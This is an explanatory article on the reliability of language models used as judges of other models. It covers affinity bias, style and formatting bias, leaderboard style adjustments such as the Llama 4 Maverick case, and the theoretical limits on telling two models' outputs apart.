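Researchers have also let language models write capability tests for one another. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (2023), Yushi Bai and colleagues had a model write questions and grade other models' answers. In *Automated Capability Discovery* (2025), Lu, Hu and Clune had one model propose tasks to probe another's abilities. An examiner that also grades the answers is acting as an LLM judge, so its grades may reflect style as well as correctness.

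Li had GPT-5 propose some of the factual questions and told it to aim for different levels of difficulty, but about 82% of its questions ended up in the two easiest of seven levels, which a model with about 7 billion parameters could answer. A model can't reliably write questions about facts it doesn't know, so Li had to use databases for most of the harder questions.

A questioner could avoid this limit by setting problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. It might multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, or ask for a program and test it. It would still need results from other models to interpret a score, just as Li needed the 93 open models of known size.

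## Judging which of two models is more capable

A judge with an answer key can rank two models by counting their correct answers, but without a key it has to decide which answers are correct, so its own mistakes affect the ranking.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style benchmark. They had 39 models answer each question twice, once by choosing from a list of options and once in free text. Nine judges, all open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. A model's score from each judge was the share of its free-text answers that the judge marked as right.

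To check these scores, five of the larger judges marked the answers again with the correct option in the prompt, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. Most judges had ranked strong and weak models correctly but accepted too many wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B was lenient with every model. Qwen2.5 72B caught many of the weak models' mistakes but was more lenient with stronger models.

A lenient judge can still rank models correctly. If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly:

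score = a × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Models that are right 80% and 50% of the time would score 88% and 77.5%. The order is correct, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 10.5. A true gap of three points would shrink to about one, which sampling error could easily hide.

The ranking is reliable only if the judge accepts wrong answers from both models at the same rate. If it accepted 85% of the weaker model's wrong answers, that model would score 90% and rank above the stronger one.

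### Mistakes that the judge would make too

Goel and colleagues suspected that judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because accurate models agree often just by being right. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, compared with 50% for two models with 50% accuracy. The researchers' measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), corrects for this:

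similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, right or wrong. Chance agreement is what that probability would be if the models kept their accuracies but answered independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of questions with ten options. By chance, they would both be right 36% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 2% of the time, for a total of about 38%. If they agree on 60% of questions, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38), or about 0.36. A similarity of zero means that they agree no more often than expected from their accuracies.

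All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble a capable judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy on the multiple-choice version, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, all still significant. The researchers call this affinity bias, a term for recruiters' preference for candidates like themselves.

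In their regressions, when Llama 3.1 8B was the judge, ten extra points of accuracy raised a model's score by about five points, and so did an extra 0.05 of similarity to the judge. A model could therefore make up for being ten points less accurate by being slightly more similar to the judge. With Qwen2.5 72B as the judge, it would need about 0.22 of extra similarity.

In Goel and colleagues' main example of a reversed ranking, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers by its small relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen 7B's multiple-choice accuracy was 41% and Llama 70B's was 51%. Part of Qwen 7B's lead may be deserved, because the researchers also report that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well in free text. This strength in free text may also inflate the measured bias of Qwen and Gemma judges, but it is a less likely explanation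 for the bias of the Llama and Mistral judges.

The results are also correlational, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. A strong model's wrong answers may be more convincing than a weak model's, which would make Qwen2.5 72B more lenient with strong models even if it shared none of their mistakes.

An extreme case shows how shared mistakes can hide a real gap in capability. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and accepts only answers that match its own. Model A is unrelated to the judge, while model B had much the same training as the judge.

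| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 70 |
| Correct answers that match the judge's | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 1 | 15 |
| Answers the judge accepts | 57 | 78 |

The judge gives B credit for 15 wrong answers that match its own, and denies A credit for 24 correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong. Real judges are less rigid, since a good argument can lead them to accept an answer they wouldn't have given. But A's lead comes entirely from questions that A gets right and B gets wrong, and a judge that makes B's mistakes on those questions can't detect that lead.

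Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 92 errors that one judge made on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Three other judges repeated those errors in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. In some of these cases, the reference label itself may be doubtful. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that clustered errors can raise Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of internal consistency, so the judge with the highest alpha may not be the most accurate.

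Shared mistakes may also become more common. When Goel and colleagues compared 130 open models, the more accurate models' mistakes were more alike, even between models from different developers.

### Does a judge need to know the answer?

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had eleven judges answer questions and then mark answers by three generally weaker models. On MMLU-Pro, the judges' F1 scores for identifying correct answers were 86% to 91% on questions they had answered correctly themselves, and 33% to 55% on the rest.

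This looks like strong evidence that judging depends on knowledge, but a judge that accepted every answer would show a similar gap. If c is the share of answers that are correct, its F1 score is:

F1 = 2c ÷ (1 + c)

Questions that a judge gets wrong tend to be hard, so the other models will often get them wrong too. If those models were right on 80% of the questions that the judge could answer and 25% of the questions that it couldn't, the judge could accept every answer and get an F1 score of 89% on the first group and 40% on the second.

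The judges did lean in this direction, and on MMLU-Pro the share of answers they marked as correct was 11 to 22 points too high. Lin and colleagues therefore controlled for whether the marked answer was correct when they measured the correlation between a judge's success at answering a question and its success at marking an answer to it. The correlations were 0.13 to 0.29 on MMLU-Pro. Across three datasets, all 33 were positive, but 25 were below 0.3. Knowing the answer therefore helps a judge mark it, but much less than the F1 scores suggest.

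Judges often accept wrong answers even to questions they can answer correctly. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% when marking wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions they had answered correctly. A judge may follow the reasoning it is given without solving the problem again.

Lin and colleagues put the judge's own earlier answer in the prompt as a reference. This raised the correlations by about 0.35 on average, and on MMLU-Pro it improved marking by judges that could answer more than half the questions. They warn that a judge may reject correct answers because its own are wrong. The method also makes a real judge more like the imaginary one in the table above, so it could give a further advantage to models that share the judge's mistakes.

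### Predicting one's own mistakes and another model's

If a model has private knowledge of what it knows, it should predict its own mistakes better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B on graded answers to about 10,000 MMLU questions. Each model learned to predict whether its own answers and the other model's were correct, either from the question alone or from the question and the answer. AUC here is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one.

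| Predictor | Author of the answers | AUC, question only | AUC, question and answer | Accuracy, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 | 84.6% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 | 84.4% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 | 84.4% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 | 80.7% |

Xiao and colleagues mostly compare accuracies, which are not very informative here. Qwen predicted its own correctness from the question alone with 83.1% accuracy, but it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would do as well. The AUC figures are more informative, and they also support the conclusion that neither model had a clear advantage in predicting its own correctness, since Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting both models' correctness from the question.

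When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since Llama answers only 78.3% of MMLU correctly. Their test of five smaller models without fine-tuning supports this. Qwen3 8B was the best predictor for all five models' answers, including its own, but its AUC was lowest on its own. A judge's ability seems to matter more for judging correctness than whether it wrote the answer.

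A trained predictor might also help rank models it has never seen. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on eight models' graded MMLU answers and tested it on two other models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen3 32B. Its predicted probabilities were off by about two and three percentage points on average, so averaging them over many questions should give a good estimate of a new model's accuracy. On TriviaQA, a different set of questions, the error was 10.5 points, which could easily hide a modest gap between two models. Recalibrating the predictor with a small share of that dataset reduced the error.

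### A Polish legal exam

The clearest case of a model failing to tell good work from bad comes from the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 11B, a small Polish model, each write a judgment on the exam's case. The official exam committee marked the three judgments, and so did GPT-4o, using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

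| Author | Use of legal provisions (out of 30): committee | Use of legal provisions: GPT-4o | Total (out of 100): committee | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 11B | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three papers, while GPT-4o passed them comfortably. GPT-4o could have marked high and still ranked the papers correctly, but it also reduced a 29-point gap between the best and worst papers to five points and reversed the order of the top two.

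Missing knowledge can't fully explain this, because GPT-4o had the correct analysis. Perhaps it didn't compare the long arguments with that analysis step by step. Polished legal prose probably helped GPT-4.1, whose paper looked authentic at first even to the committee, but it doesn't explain Bielik's mark, because Bielik's paper lacked a complete header and proper legal terminology. For language, the committee gave Bielik's paper three out of ten, while GPT-4o gave all three papers eight.

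The experiment used only one case, three papers and one judge. GPT-4o marked each paper separately, and it might have detected Bielik's weaknesses if it had compared the papers directly.

The exam's multiple-choice section didn't separate GPT-4.1 from Bielik much better, even though its answers were checkable. With a search system, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70% on 50 questions, a difference of two questions. The section tested knowledge of the law rather than the ability to apply it, and a ranking on one may not hold for the other.

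### When judges rank models correctly

Judges are much more reliable when they only have to compare a short answer with a correct one. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that a judge given the correct answers agreed with a human annotator on 98% to 100% of short factual answers. This approach can also work for legal questions. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where each legal question had an official answer, a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It erred mostly by being too strict, rejecting answers that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepting answers that people rejected in 0.9%.

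An answer key can also introduce shared errors. If it omits a correct answer, every judge that relies on it may reject that answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several judges can't remove an error they all share.

A ranking is most trustworthy when one model is far better than the other, the answers can be checked, and the judge is good at the subject. A large gap in ability also made self-recognition easier in the experiments that used Elo scores. Rankings are least trustworthy when the models are close in ability, when the judge makes the same mistakes as the weaker model, or when the task requires long arguments that the judge can't check.

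A sample of answers with known marks can reveal whether a judge treats two models differently. The researcher measures how many correct and wrong answers the judge accepts from each model, then reverses the earlier formula:

a = (score − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

For the weaker model that scored 90% earlier, this gives (0.90 − 0.85) ÷ (0.95 − 0.85), or 50%, its true accuracy. However, a small error in the estimated acceptance rates can change the result substantially, because the judge accepts wrong answers almost as often as correct ones. If the judge actually accepted 85% of wrong answers but the estimate from the sample was 87%, the corrected accuracy would fall from 50% to about 38%.

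## Style that hides or imitates capability

A judge may accept more wrong answers from one model than from another simply because the first writes more persuasively, which can make a weak model look strong. A strong model can also lose marks when its answers are correct but plain.

### Small models that sounded like ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's replies and reported that the resulting models performed nearly as well as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer.

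The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Because that figure includes ties, it doesn't mean they usually preferred the imitation. GPT-4's judgments followed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more.

Tests with checkable answers gave a very different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects Wikipedia covers.

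| Model | No imitation | Trained on general ChatGPT conversations | Trained on ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

General imitation made both models worse at these questions and did not improve their results on MMLU or HumanEval. Narrow imitation worked much better. Training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs narrowed the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT by seven points, so a student model can learn substance from its teacher when the training examples cover the task.

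By contrast, the imitation models copied ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA without imitation training also gave a list in 13% of cases and the most heavily trained imitation in 81%, compared with 83% for a second reply from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 judged 98% of the imitation's answers to be authoritative in tone, the same share as for ChatGPT's. Training on 20 million tokens was enough to reach that share.

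One example in the paper shows the difficulty the crowd workers faced. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the imitation model both wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but Gudibande and colleagues describe the imitation model's as completely inaccurate. They had also left out programming prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, which removed some of the prompts where a lack of skill would have been easiest to prove.

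### Distillation since 2023

The finding about style has held up well, as Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned models and Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude both suggest.

The finding about capability has held up less well. Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets most of its ability from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly helps it use what it learned there. Their evidence came from models with at most 13 billion parameters, trained by plain supervised fine-tuning on roughly a thousandth as much text as pretraining uses. They noted that reinforcement learning or better-chosen data might do more. The general claim no longer describes how developers improve their models, because post-training plays a growing role.

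Developers also distil different material now. In 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models largely on worked solutions by its much bigger reasoning model, R1. This resembles the narrow imitation that succeeded in 2023, because the training text contains the steps that lead to a correct answer. A model that sounds like a stronger one may therefore have acquired some of its skill too, but readers can't tell how much from its style. A developer could also deliberately train or instruct a model to copy another model's style, which would make style poor evidence of identity too.

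### Llama 4 on a voting leaderboard

Two versions of one model showed in 2025 how much a model's style can affect its votes on a leaderboard. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April, it advertised an Elo score of 1417 on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena. The launch text, reproduced in Willison's *llama 4*, attributes that score to an "experimental chat version". The score put Meta in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users who downloaded the public model soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version.

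LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. That version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena tightened its rules and added the public version to the leaderboard, where several older models beat it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

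Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not dispute the explanation. In a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025), he said it was "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to top the leaderboard. He said the released version was not tuned that way, "so it's further down".

The two versions presumably shared the same pretraining, so most of the gap in their ratings probably came from the tuning. We can't tell from the votes alone whether the tuning also changed what the model could do. But voters notice longer answers and emoticons at once, while an error may take them several minutes to find.

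Developers could also benefit from testing many versions and releasing only the most popular. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that LMArena let some of them test several private variants at once without publishing the results, and that Meta had done so just before the Llama 4 release. Selecting the top scorer raises the score even if the variants are equally good. If a developer tests ten of them and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high. If the variants also differ in style, the developer will tend to pick the one whose style voters like best, even without knowing what that style is.

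### How leaderboards adjust for style

The group that runs the leaderboard had introduced a correction the year before. LMSYS (2024) added four features to the regression that turns votes into ratings: the length of each answer in tokens, and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. In simplified form:

log-odds that a voter prefers A = (strength of A − strength of B) + sum of (coefficient × difference in each style feature)

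Voters compare the same two models many times, and the difference in length between the models' answers varies from prompt to prompt. The regression can therefore estimate how much length itself affects votes, and it estimates each model's strength as if both answers had the same style.

In 2025 the leaderboard's operators extended the list to emojis and to tone, from very negative to very positive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives coefficients of 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and −0.004 for emojis. If these are ordinary log-odds for features on a standardised scale, an answer one unit longer would win 56% of votes against an equally good one, an advantage of about 41 Elo points. One more unit of headers would add about five points. The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking after the adjustment, and Claude 3.7 rose. These coefficients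 suggest that length raised Maverick's rating far more than emojis did, although emojis were the most conspicuous feature of its answers.

The adjustment can remove too much of a model's lead. Suppose model A leads model B by 100 points and its answers are always one unit longer. The regression would attribute 41 of those points to length and leave A with a lead of 59. That is right if the extra text is padding, but if it is a step that B leaves out, the regression penalises A for being more thorough. Arena's *Sentiment Control* acknowledges a similar problem with tone, since cheerful answers may also be better.

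It can also remove too little, because it covers only the features someone thought to measure. Confident phrasing isn't among them, although it was one of the first things the models in the 2023 experiment learned.

The same approach works for leaderboards that use a language model as the judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts the judge's verdicts for length, which made the benchmark harder to game with wordy answers and brought its results closer to Chatbot Arena's. But Arena's voters also reward length, so closer agreement with them is weak evidence that the adjusted judge is better at recognising correct answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another voting leaderboard that controls for style.

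### Good answers in plain form

A preference for polish also works against models that write plainly. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured this with 50 questions, each answered once in markdown and once in plain prose with the same content. Five judges saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie, which would have been the right verdict each time. Two people then compared the answers to 30 of the questions.

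| Who chose | Markdown | Plain prose | Markdown share of all choices, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |
| Two human annotators | 57% | 43% | 57% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown far more often than the people did. If the remaining verdicts were ties, as assumed in the last column, Llama's preference was nearly as strong as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and GPT-4o's matched the human rate.

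The human figure is the weak part of the comparison. Soumik was one of the two annotators, who agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 percentage points, but the true margin may be wider because both annotators judged the same 30 pairs. Even a human rate of 70% would leave a clear gap between the humans and the two Gemini models, but a different group of readers might value formatting more than these two did.

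The judges' preference also depended on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematical questions but showed no preference in creative writing. Soumik suggests that the judges may be responding to a real advantage, since a numbered list can make a calculation easier to follow. That would make some of the preference reasonable, but a model would still lose marks for writing a correct calculation as a paragraph.

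Plain formatting could make a stronger model lose most comparisons. A 90% preference for markdown is equivalent to a 382-point Elo advantage. Suppose a model that writes in plain text would win 80% of comparisons against a rival if both used the same format. If the two effects add on the Elo scale, it would win only 31% when the rival uses markdown.

This is probably too pessimistic, because the judges had only format to go on in Soumik's pairs. In a separate test, they chose a full answer over a shortened copy in 88% to 100% of cases. They differed more when one answer was longer only because of padding. Llama and the two Gemini models still preferred the longer answer, as did many judges of code in the recognition experiments. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version.

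Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced their preference for markdown but did not remove it. Soumik measures this preference as the share of markdown choices minus the share of prose choices. It fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. A more elaborate prompt, which added a scoring rubric and showed each pair in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A judge can therefore agree with people more often without becoming less sensitive to formatting.

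### A false fact or a sarcastic tone

Neither of Soumik's tests shows how a judge weighs style against correctness. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) damaged a model's answers in several ways and measured how much its benchmark score fell, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Making one important fact in each answer false lowered the score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%, although the instructions for both rewrites were to keep every factual claim.

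These percentages don't measure how much a judge values truth in general. One false statement may leave most of an answer correct, and an extremely compressed answer may be hard to use. A judge can also reasonably penalise sarcasm, since few users want it. But the judge may not have noticed the false facts, in which case telling it what to prioritise wouldn't help.

Feuer and colleagues also had four judges score style, correctness and other qualities separately. The style scores correlated almost perfectly with the overall scores (r = 0.999), compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the overall scores, because a judge's overall preference for an answer may raise all of that answer's separate scores.

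*Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly found that answers with factual errors were rated above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Its remedy was to rate each quality separately instead of asking for one overall score, which helps with accuracy only if the judge can find the errors. Separate ratings made language models better at judging factual accuracy but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations.

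### One research idea in fifteen versions

Research proposals are harder to judge, because nobody can look up whether an untested idea is good. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by making the idea wordier, grander or more confident. Others changed the substance by removing supporting detail or by adding a logical flaw or useful information. The rest combined changes, such as a flawed argument in confident language. Six judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

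Their measure of style bias subtracts the plain version's score from both the styled version's and a neutral paraphrase's. The plain score cancels out, which leaves:

style bias = average of |score of styled version − score of neutral paraphrase|

The other two measures are the share of pairs in which the version with better substance scores higher, and the share in which a plain, good version beats a polished, poor one. The table gives the results for the general-purpose judges when they saw only the idea.

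| Judge | Style bias, in points | Better substance scores higher | Plain and good beats polished and poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.78 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.31 | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.35 | 2% | 1% |

Because equal scores count as failures, a score of 51% doesn't mean that a judge is guessing. A judge that gave every idea the same mark would get 0% in the last two columns and a perfect zero for style bias. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a style bias of 0.08 and scored 0% on both other measures when it also received a fixed set of abstracts from the idea's field. Low style bias is therefore good only if the judge can still tell good ideas from bad ones. The larger Qwen model had less style bias than the smaller one but was worse at recognising substance.

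The style bias figures are somewhat inflated because they use absolute differences, which count random variation in a judge's scores as bias. They also don't show whether a style raised or lowered the score. Style had the greatest effect on scores for clarity, which presentation ought to influence. Its average effect of 0.70 points on feasibility scores is harder to justify.

The rewrites didn't always preserve the substance either. Two annotators checked a sample and found that about 93% of the pairs had the same scientific content. The share was 87.5% for the version that combined grand claims with emphasis on novelty and usefulness, so some of its score changes may have been justified by changes in content.

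Ji and colleagues tested whether style changes which ideas a judge selects by ranking all 600 ideas in the plain version and again in each style. On average, the membership of the top five changed by 4.6% and that of the top 30 by 15.9%. All the ideas in each ranking had the same style, so an equal bonus for every idea would not have changed the order. The effect on the shortlist could be larger in a real competition, where some applicants write grandly and others plainly.

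Instructing the judges to take style into account barely helped. Ji and colleagues had more success with a small helper model that identifies a proposal's style and gives the judge instructions on what to disregard. With it, the four general-purpose judges scored the better idea higher in 76% of pairs, up from 50%, and scored the plain, good version above the polished, poor one in 90%, up from 55%. The helper mostly improved how well the judges assess substance. Style still affected their scores, and their average style bias fell only from 0.57 to 0.50.

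### Errors that remain after restyling

Experiments that alter style can show that style affects a judge's verdicts, but not how many of the judge's ordinary mistakes it causes. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with judges' mistakes instead. For *RealMath-Eval*, they collected 224 handwritten exam answers by high-school students to 14 mathematics problems, converted them to text and had experts mark them step by step. Four language models then marked the same answers with the reference solution and marking scheme in the prompt.

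Gemini 3 Pro gave the same mark as the expert on 37.7% of the answers and was off by two points or more on 28.7%. A second human marker agreed with the expert on 82% of a sample of 50 answers and never differed by as much as two points, so the marking scheme was reasonably clear. All four judges did better on language models' solutions to the same problems, and Gemini was off by two points or more on 12.8% of those.

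Students skip steps and use unusual notation, but this untidiness does not seem to explain most of Gemini's large grading errors. Mao and colleagues took 72 answers that Gemini had misgraded by at least two points and had them rewritten in a standard format with the same reasoning. Gemini was still off by at least two points on 64 of them (88.9%) and matched the expert's grade on only two.

Even the eight improvements may not all be due to style. Mao and colleagues had selected these answers because Gemini failed on them, so Gemini would probably have done better on a few by luck if it had marked the original text again. On the other hand, a rewrite that keeps a student's missing step also keeps part of what made the answer hard to mark. The experiment is good evidence that layout and wording were not the main cause of Gemini's large errors. It provides less evidence about small errors, and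 none about whether polishing a wrong answer would have raised its mark.

Gemini's large errors seem to come mostly from misjudging substance. Of 64 examined closely, 26 were disagreements with the expert about how serious a mistake was, often because Gemini gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The other 18 involved skipped steps or non-standard presentation, so style may have contributed to some of those.

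Mao and colleagues suggest that students' reasoning is less familiar to the judges, in which case reformatting the solutions would not solve the problem. This explanation resembles the affinity bias towards models that make the same mistakes. To measure familiarity, they used a separate language model and recorded, at each step of a faulty solution, the highest probability it had given to any token in the next step. The average was 0.33 for solutions by language models and 0.11 for students' solutions, and it fell to 0.06 when they put the students' steps in a standard style. The measure favours longer steps, which contain more tokens that might match, but a check with perplexity also suggested that the students' reasoning was less familiar.

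### How style can relate to capability

The effect of style on a comparison depends on how style relates to capability among the models compared. Suppose model A's answers are enough better than model B's to give it a 100-point lead if both wrote in the same style, and a judge's preference for style adds to or subtracts from that lead.

| Relation between style and capability | Effect of style | Share of comparisons that A wins |
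|---|---|---|
| Same style | None | 64% |
| Style follows capability | 60 points for A | 72% |
| Style is independent of capability | 60 points for either model | 72% or 56% |
| B's developer has optimised its style for the judge | 150 points for B | 43% |

When style tracks capability, a judge can rank models correctly without checking their answers. The judge will exaggerate the gap between the models, though, and adjusting for style may remove credit that the better model deserves. The ranking is only as reliable as the correlation between style and capability, which a developer can break by fine-tuning a weak model on a strong model's replies.

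Style can also be independent of capability, as with Claude Haiku 4.5's and Grok 4 Fast's use of docstrings. For any one pair of models, such a difference causes a constant error in favour of one model. Asking more questions makes the result more precise but doesn't reduce this error. The right remedy here is to give both models' answers the same format, because the format carries no information about which model is better.

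Optimising style to please the judge is the most damaging case, because the weaker model may end up with the more attractive answers. Meta did this openly with human voters. Training on a judge's preferences can also do it unintentionally. Feuer and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters that ranked above GPT-4 on a benchmark with an LLM judge because its answers were wordy, didactic and blandly polite. Such preferences are easy to create. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data can introduce a significant format bias.

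Adjustments for style are least reliable in this third case. A leaderboard estimates its coefficients from past votes on a fixed list of features, and a developer who can no longer gain from length can look for a feature that isn't on the list. Reformatting has the same weakness, because it can remove headers and bold type but leaves an authoritative tone intact. Questions with checkable answers are a better defence, because marking them doesn't depend on presentation.

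## What a test that relies on a model's discrimination can show

Many tests have no answer key and depend on whether a judge can tell two kinds of text apart. The judge may be a person, a language model or a trained classifier, and the same result from probability theory limits how well any of them can do this.

### The best score any judge could get

Suppose two models answer a question with one word, and all three possible words are equally good answers:

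| Reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 50% | 30% |
| "sure" | 20% | 20% |
| "okay" | 30% | 50% |

A judge sees a one-word reply that is equally likely to come from model A or model B, and has to name its author. Its best strategy is to name the model that writes that word more often, so it answers A for "yes" and B for "okay", and guesses for "sure". This strategy is right 60% of the time, which is the highest accuracy any judge could achieve.

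This limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the models' output distributions. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any one set of outputs. In the example, A gives the set containing only "yes" a probability of 50%, and B gives it 30%. No other set has a larger difference, so TV is 0.2. TV is 0 for models with identical distributions and 1 for models that share no possible outputs.

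Let E be the set of outputs that a judge attributes to A, and let A(E) and B(E) be the probabilities that each model's output falls in that set. Then:

accuracy = ½ × A(E) + ½ × (1 − B(E)) = ½ + ½ × (A(E) − B(E))

The difference in the last bracket can't be larger than TV, so:

best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) ÷ 2

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that the best detector compares how probable a text is under each of the two possible sources, as the judge in the example does.

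A judge that sees one text from each model has more to go on, and its best score in the example is 62%. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives a general limit on the AUC, which is also the share of such pairs that a detector ranks correctly:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV² ÷ 2

With a TV of 0.2, this limit is 68%. Two models reach it only if a fifth of each model's outputs are ones the other never produces, and they otherwise write identically.

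Nobody can list every possible essay with its probability, so in practice researchers learn about TV from how well some judge tells the texts apart. The judge's score can set a minimum for TV but not a maximum, so a poor score doesn't show that TV is small. The highest accuracy Sun and colleagues' classifier reached in separating one model's sampling methods was 59.6%. If that figure is exact, TV for that pair of methods is at least 0.19.

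### Rewriting the texts and collecting more of them

Applying the same rewriting procedure to both authors' texts can't increase TV, because a judge with the originals could rewrite them itself before deciding. The rewritten texts therefore can't allow a better score than the originals, though they may allow an equally good one. In the example, changing every "yes" to "sure" leaves TV at 0.2. Changing every "okay" to "yes" reduces TV to 0, since both models then write "yes" 80% of the time and "sure" 20%.

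The condition matters because giving each author a different paraphraser, as Armstrong did, can add a new signal. The rule also applies only to the best possible score. A particular judge may do better when rewriting removes a cue that misled it, which probably explains why DeepSeek did better on normalized code.

More samples make identification easier. Suppose a judge is right about each reply with a probability of 60%, and it names whichever model it chose for most of 25 independent replies from one source:

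chance of naming the right model = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 13 to 25

The result is about 85%, compared with 68% for five replies and 98% for 101. A judge that ignored "sure" instead of guessing would reach about 87% with 25 replies. According to *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), the TV between whole batches of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow. So, in principle, even two very similar models can be told apart with enough text.

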